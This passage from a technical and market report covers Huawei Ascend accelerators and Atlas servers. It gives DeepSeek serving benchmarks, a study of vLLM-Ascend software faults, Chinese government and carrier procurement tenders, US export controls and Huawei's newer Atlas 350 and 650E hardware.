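Quantizing a model on the Duo is also difficult. *DeepSeek R1 Distill 量化说明*, msModelSlim's instructions for the distilled models, limits quantization to one chip, and the model has to fit in that chip's memory. Each 310P has 24 or 48 GB, but the 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 GB in BF16, so owners would have to quantize it on other hardware or download one that is already quantized.

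### R1 on the Atlas 800I A3

Newer software and the A3 generation have made R1 considerably faster. SGLang is another open-source serving program, and its page of tuned configurations, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives results for prompts of about 3,500 tokens and answers of about 1,500. The last column is the number of simultaneous requests divided by the time per token. Actual output would be lower because some requests are still in prefill at any moment.

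| A3 cards | Format | Simultaneous requests | Time per token | Most output possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | W8A8 | 32 | 16 ms | 2,000 tokens/s |
| 32 | W8A8 | 1,024 | 50 ms | 20,480 tokens/s |
| 16 | W4A8 | 416 | 50 ms | 8,320 tokens/s |
| 8 | W4A8 | 224 | 50 ms | 4,480 tokens/s |

The same 32 cards can serve 32 users at about 62 tokens per second each, or 1,024 users at 20 tokens per second each. The slower configuration produces up to ten times as much total output. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, the time per token in the faster configuration rises to 20.5 ms.

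The 32 cards occupy four servers. Two do only prefill, and the other two work together on decode. When both stages share processors, the prefill of a new prompt can interrupt other answers and make them arrive unevenly. The eight-card configuration can have this problem because it has to run both stages on one server. Its 4-bit weights leave more memory for users, but 4-bit weights can also lower accuracy, as they did in Huawei's tests of Pangu Pro MoE.

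On the same server, vLLM's settings allow at most 64 simultaneous requests with W8A8 weights, while SGLang's allow 224 with W4A8. These limits don't directly compare the two programs, because vLLM's settings allow each conversation to be twice as long.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026, and Huawei announced support for them across its large Ascend systems. Colorlight's May notice, *DeepSeek V4 Accelerates Deployment on Ascend Platform, Empowering Large-Scale AI Applications* (2026), reports that a Huawei partner ran V4 on the Atlas 800 A3. The notice is promotional and gives no speeds, but the open-source guides are more specific.

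V4-Flash, the smaller model, takes up about 300 GB in W8A8. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, it runs on one A2 or A3 server, whereas R1 needed two A2s. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* runs it on half an A3 server, which has as much memory as a whole A2 (512 GB). V4-Pro is much larger and, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, needs two A3 servers or four A2s even with 4-bit weights. All these versions still depend on converted weights, though vLLM also lists a server with the newer Ascend 950DT that runs V4-Flash in its original format.

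SGLang tested V4-Flash in W8A8 with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, at 50 ms per token. One server with eight A3 cards handled 160 requests at once. Two such servers, one running prefill and the other decode, handled 800, five times as many, though some of the 800 were probably waiting for prefill.

Both configurations use DSpark, a method of drafting several tokens ahead for the main model to check. DeepSeek released V4-Flash weights with DSpark on 31 July 2026, and vLLM-Ascend supports them on A2 and A3 servers from version 0.25.0. According to a remark in vLLM's guide, output with DSpark exceeds 50 tokens per second, twice the speed with the older multi-token prediction, but the guide gives no test conditions.

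### A field study of the software's faults

These guides show configurations that their developers got to work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, which appeared in July 2026, describes how much can go wrong before a configuration works. Its author, Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used CANN and vLLM-Ascend 0.13 on one machine with sixteen Ascend 910 devices of 64 GB each. The device count matches the sixteen dies of an Atlas 800 A3, although Yu does not name the server.

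Yu ran two models on it. V4-Flash, in W8A8, graded the answers of twenty other language models on values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. The second was a custom model, about 540 GB in BF16, that joined V4-Flash to an image-reading component from Qwen3.5.

They needed twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend's source code to run correctly. In one case, the program started normally but crashed on the first real prompt because it hadn't set aside memory that the image model needed. In another, Yu had put the image model's early layers on eight devices and its later layers on the other eight, and vLLM-Ascend merged several separate streams of data as they passed between the two groups. This fault was harder to notice because the model kept answering, though incorrectly. Yu therefore recommends comparing results with a trusted system rather than relying on a successful start.

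Yu also had to turn off features that make serving faster. FlashComm, a way of dividing data among processors, did not work with image inputs, and neither did a combined operation for routing tokens to experts. The image model ran in eager mode instead of the faster graph mode. Yu found it safest to run the text model without multi-token prediction.

Under sustained load, the processors sometimes tried to read memory addresses that did not exist, which crashed the serving process. The error codes did not help identify the cause. Yu worked around the problem with a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

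The text model's output peaked at about four streams of requests and fell at six, where each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. These stream counts aren't directly comparable to SGLang's 160 simultaneous requests, because dozens of requests were waiting at six streams, so each stream must have carried many. Yu blames the operator library and the scheduler for the low peak, but provides no matching test on Nvidia hardware to show how much better CUDA would do.

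Both models eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 per cent on MMMU, a test of questions with pictures, and matched or exceeded its results in the software it was built with. Yu concludes that engineering work costs more than the hardware, but gives no prices or hours. The study covers only one machine and one line of software, with models chosen from the hardest cases. Yu says that simpler models would cause fewer problems and that later versions have probably fixed some of the faults.

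Some of that has probably happened, since vLLM's guide for V4-Flash, which uses version 0.22 and later, recommends FlashComm, multi-token prediction and graph mode together. But the guide covers the text model, and the FlashComm failure involved images. Working settings also do not show that the memory faults are gone. Yu also found that V4-Flash's attention could be split at most eight ways. The guide stays within that limit, but vLLM splits V4-Pro sixteen ways, so the limit probably comes from the smaller model rather than the hardware.

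The newer guides support Yu's complaint that a working setup depends on the exact software version. Yu controlled FlashComm through an environment variable that vLLM-Ascend has since deprecated in favour of a different option, so anyone who upgrades has to revise the old startup script.

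## Who buys them, and what is replacing them?

Huawei sells much of its Ascend hardware through Chinese server makers, which put their own names on it. This makes the buyers hard to trace, because they may tender for Ascend machines without naming Huawei or Atlas. Some buyers ask only for "CANN ecosystem" devices, meaning machines that run Huawei's software layer. Others list core counts and memory sizes that match an Atlas server's.

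A bid in the southern region of Guangxi is an example of the renaming. China Mobile Guangxi's *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函* (2026), a declaration that the bidder's products count as domestic, lists a "KunTai A924", an H3C "UniServer R5560 G5 A2" and a Tsinghua Tongfang "A800I A2". The last is Huawei's model name, Atlas 800I A2, with "Atlas" shortened to "A". The listed manufacturer is a computer company in Wuxi. The declaration names no processors, so the link to Ascend is inferred from the product names and the specification that the bid apparently answered.

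### China Mobile's inference tender

The state-owned carrier China Mobile made one of the largest known purchases in 2025, through a tender for AI inference devices for 2025 and 2026. According to *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025), a Securities Times article reprinted by Wallstreetcn, the carrier awarded more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in six packages. Two packages of CANN devices accounted for about 3.4 billion yuan, or two-thirds of the total. The other four, worth just over 1.7 billion yuan, were for "CUDA ecosystem" devices.

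Henan Kunlun won about 837 million yuan of the CANN business, Huakun Zhenyu 668 million and Yangtze Computing 597 million. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) identifies all three as Huawei partners that sell Ascend servers. Together they won 2.1 billion yuan, so other companies must have won the remaining 1.3 billion. Neither account gives the number or models of the servers. An "inference device" could be an Atlas 800I A2, a newer A3 or a host full of 300I Duo cards, which differ greatly in speed.

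China Mobile's CUDA packages don't necessarily contain Nvidia processors. ZTE, H3C and Inspur won them, and Kunlunxin, a chip designer 59 per cent owned by Baidu, announced that it would supply CUDA-compatible chips to ZTE and H3C, among others. (Kunlunxin is not Henan Kunlun, the Huawei partner.) A Reuters report in The Standard puts Kunlunxin's orders for China Mobile's AI projects at more than 1 billion yuan. If all of those orders belong to this tender, Kunlunxin accounts for more than half the value of the CUDA packages. According to Reuters, such chips appeal to developers because they run existing CUDA programs better than Ascend does, which makes it easier to switch from Nvidia.

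Huawei competes with other Chinese chipmakers to supply the carriers. According to MLex, China Mobile uses Biren's processors at its computing centre in Hohhot and Cambricon's in Harbin. It also plans a network of 100,000 accelerator cards by 2028, all with Chinese chips, but has not named the suppliers. China Telecom has opened a commercial "Ascend Supernode" centre with Huawei in Shaoguan, in Guangdong province. By contrast, the large private companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent preferred Nvidia's H20, a processor for the Chinese market, until the United States restricted its export in April 2025.

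### What government buyers asked for

A specification for one small government purchase, posted on Guangxi's procurement site in June 2026, requires a server with four 96 GB Huawei Atlas 300I Duo cards and two Chinese CPUs at least as fast as a 32-core Kunpeng 920. The supplier may not substitute another brand. The specification identifies the buyer only as "the owner unit" and does not show whether the server was installed.

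The four cards would have 384 GB of memory, enough for two copies of the 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model in Huawei's recommended configuration. The buyer also wants software for building chatbots that draw on its own documents, and for training, fine-tuning and quantizing models. Those last three are demanding tasks for inference cards, especially as Huawei's quantization tool can use only one of the Duo's chips at a time.

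The bid with the renamed servers appears to belong to a larger Guangxi project, for which the regional government's information centre budgeted 72 million yuan to rent computing power (广西壮族自治区信息中心, 2026). China Mobile Guangxi's declaration matches the second lot's equipment list item by item, including a misspelling of "Leaf" as "Lea" in the name of a network switch. That lot has a budget of 15.2 million yuan and covers thirteen servers with eight accelerators each. Seven of them need accelerators with 64 GB of HBM and 1,600 GB per second of bandwidth, like the Ascend 910B. For four of those seven, the required 16-bit speed is 376 TFLOPS, a figure Huawei's engineers have published for one of their cards.

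By these minimum figures, the seven servers would supply 54 per cent of the lot's computing speed, and ZTE machines with x86-compatible CPUs would supply the rest. The declaration isn't proof that China Mobile Guangxi won this second lot. The first lot has a budget of 41.9 million yuan for ten servers with 180 GB accelerators, whose memory, speed and connections match Nvidia's B200. So the regional government wanted both Ascend-like hardware and something much faster for the same project.

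In July 2026 Beijing's municipal big-data centre invited bids of up to 27.46 million yuan for government-cloud hardware. The tender, 北京市大数据中心's *北京市政务云算扩容项目智能算力购置部分* (2026), excludes imports and names neither Ascend nor Atlas. Its main item is a batch of sixteen machines called "GPU server 1", and the requirements fit the Atlas 800I A2 closely:

- CPUs with a reduced instruction set, as Kunpeng processors have, and at least 128 cores
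- at least 512 GB of HBM
- direct links between all the accelerators, at 390 GB per second or more
- eight network ports of 200 gigabits per second

Bidders earn points if each server has a certified 16-bit speed of 2.2 petaFLOPS (2,200 TFLOPS). They earn more if one server can run Qwen2.5-72B and all sixteen together can run DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), producing the first token in under a second and each later token in under 100 ms. The tender also covers four servers with x86-type CPUs, and bidders earn points if these are compatible with CUDA.

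The price limits of 1.08 million yuan for each of the sixteen servers and 2.01 million for each of the other four are a rare indication of what such machines cost in China. At the lower limit, China Mobile's 3.4 billion yuan would have bought about 3,100 servers, with about 25,000 processors in total. This estimate is rough because the carrier bought in bulk a year earlier and may have chosen other models.

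Not every government buyer of DeepSeek capacity wanted Chinese processors. In October 2025 Shanghai's Pudong district offered up to 6.84 million yuan for a year's use of nine servers, on which the supplier would install at least two full copies of DeepSeek and five quantized models. The tender document, 上海市浦东新区大数据中心's *中国（上海）自贸区基础云平台2025年建设项目（大模型算力扩容）*, requires NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between processors. It also bars goods imported whole, though a server assembled in China around foreign chips might still qualify. The specifications clearly describe Nvidia machines, but a general clause lets bidders propose equivalents to the listed parameters, so a supplier could in principle have offered Ascend servers.

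### A project with too many exaFLOPS

China Mobile's Guangdong subsidiary won a 155-million-yuan contract for a computing platform with Ascend 910C processors, according to TechNode, which reports a speed of 160 exaFLOPS at 16 bits. That speed seems too high for the price. An exaFLOPS is a million TFLOPS and a 910C package delivers about 758 TFLOPS, so the platform would need some 211,000 packages, or 26,000 Atlas 800 A3 servers. The contract would then pay about 730 yuan ($100) per package, including storage and networking. The three big carriers together had only a little over 100 exaFLOPS nationwide in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn.

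The figure was most likely meant to be in petaFLOPS, not exaFLOPS. A platform of 160 petaFLOPS would need about 211 packages, or 26 servers. It would cost 970,000 yuan per petaFLOPS, about twice the limit that Beijing set for its sixteen servers. That price is plausible because the contract includes newer processors with a faster interconnect and a large storage system.

### Export controls and manufacture

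American export controls affect both the supply of Ascend processors and the market for them. Since 2020, foundries that use American technology have needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei, so TSMC stopped making the original 910. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes the later 910B, but in October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took one apart and found a TSMC die, which Huawei could not have ordered openly. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. The origin of the 310P, the processor in the 300I Duo, is less clear.

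The controls also limit how Huawei can assemble a processor. Fast memory has to sit very close to the compute die, and Nvidia relies on a TSMC process called CoWoS to put it there. Huawei has no access to CoWoS and uses another method for its newest processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Huawei also uses memory it designed itself, though nobody outside the company seems to know who manufactures it.

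In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that anyone who bought or used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without a licence risked penalties, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them in violation of American rules. The department had first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke the rules, but it softened this to a warning about the risks. The threat may matter little to a Chinese carrier with no American business, but a bank or cloud company outside China has much more to lose by buying an Atlas 800. The guidance did not name the 310P, but the chips it listed were only examples, so the omission does not clear the 310P.

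### The Atlas 350 and the Atlas 650E

Huawei presented the Atlas 350, its new accelerator card, at a partner conference in Shenzhen in early 2026. The card has one Ascend 950PR processor and 112 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.4 TB per second. It performs 1.56 petaFLOPS in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that earlier Ascend processors didn't support, and is rated at 600 watts. Huawei markets it for prefill and claims it is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, but Tom's Hardware points out that the H20 has no native FP4 support, so the figure isn't a direct comparison.

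The Atlas 350 has only 17 per cent more memory than the larger Duo but 3.4 times the bandwidth. For a dense model with 32 billion 8-bit weights, this raises the maximum speed for one user from about 13 tokens per second to 44. With 4-bit weights, the Atlas 350's maximum would be about 87. A single processor can also use all of the memory, so the software does not have to split such a model in two.

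The new card appears to be much more expensive, however. Tom's Hardware repeats a reported price of 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000, but advises caution about it. Hobbyists found Duos for about $1,500, less than a tenth of that. The Atlas 350 also draws four times the power. The Duo has about three times as much bandwidth per dollar and slightly more per watt. The Atlas 350 is better suited to buyers who need quick answers or long prompts, and who would otherwise have to spread a model over several Duos.

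On Huawei's website, a page still titled *Atlas 800 AI Server* now presents a newer server, the Atlas 650E, with eight Ascend 950DT processors. The table compares it with the previous two generations.

| | Atlas 800I A2 | Atlas 800 A3 | Atlas 650E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8 × Ascend 910B | 8 × Ascend 910C | 8 × Ascend 950DT |
| Memory | 512 GB | 1,024 GB | 768 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 12.8–14.4 TB/s | 25.6 TB/s | 32 TB/s |
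| 16-bit speed | about 2,400 TFLOPS | about 6,000 TFLOPS | 3,400 TFLOPS |
| 8-bit speed | about 4,700 TOPS (integer) | about 12,000 TOPS (integer) | 6,430 TFLOPS (floating-point) |

Huawei gives the new server's memory bandwidth as 4.0 TB per second but doesn't specify whether this is for one processor or the whole server. It must be for one processor, because a total of 4.0 TB per second would be less than a third of the A2's. The figure in the table is therefore eight times Huawei's.

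The 650E is slower than an A3 server at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, and it has less memory. Its advantages are bandwidth and number formats. It reaches 12,480 TFLOPS in FP4. It also supports FP8, so a single 650E could hold DeepSeek-R1's original weights without conversion, with nearly 100 GB left for users' conversations. Even the converted model needs two A2 servers.

Huawei lists finance, government and health care among the markets for the 650E. It designed the machine for ordinary air-cooled data centres, but each one weighs 251 kg, takes up 14 rack units and draws about 14.5 kW, compared with 5.6 kW for the first Atlas 800 training server. Customers can join two 650Es so that all sixteen processors have direct links to one another.

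### Chinese demand before exports

Liang (2026) reported in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes that the Ascend 910C, the processor in the A3 servers, had sold out in China by August 2026. Chinese processors still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Demand for them is nevertheless strong, and Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. ServerNews (2026), a Russian site that relays his statement from The Register, notes that the claim rests on Huawei's own data and that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

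Huawei's plans abroad looked inconsistent in September 2026. On the 17th, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. A day later, TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) said rented Ascend 950 clusters would launch on 30 September in China and 30 November in the rest of the world. On the 21st, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that Huawei had put its worldwide launch on hold.

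These reports may be compatible. A cloud service lets foreign customers use processors that Huawei keeps, so the company could offer one without exporting hardware. It could also move the capacity back to Chinese customers if supplies ran short, which it cannot do with servers it has sold.

Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Buyers who need machines sooner have to take what is available, which keeps the older products on the market. In May 2026 China Mobile Guangxi was offering a server with the A2 name, and in July Beijing's specification fitted the same model. The Guangxi buyer wanted the 300I Duo as late as June, more than a year after Huawei's engineers had tuned a language model for it. Huawei displays the 650E most prominently on its server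 page but announces no end of sales for the Atlas 800 there. The A3 is the hardest of the older machines to get because its processors have sold out.
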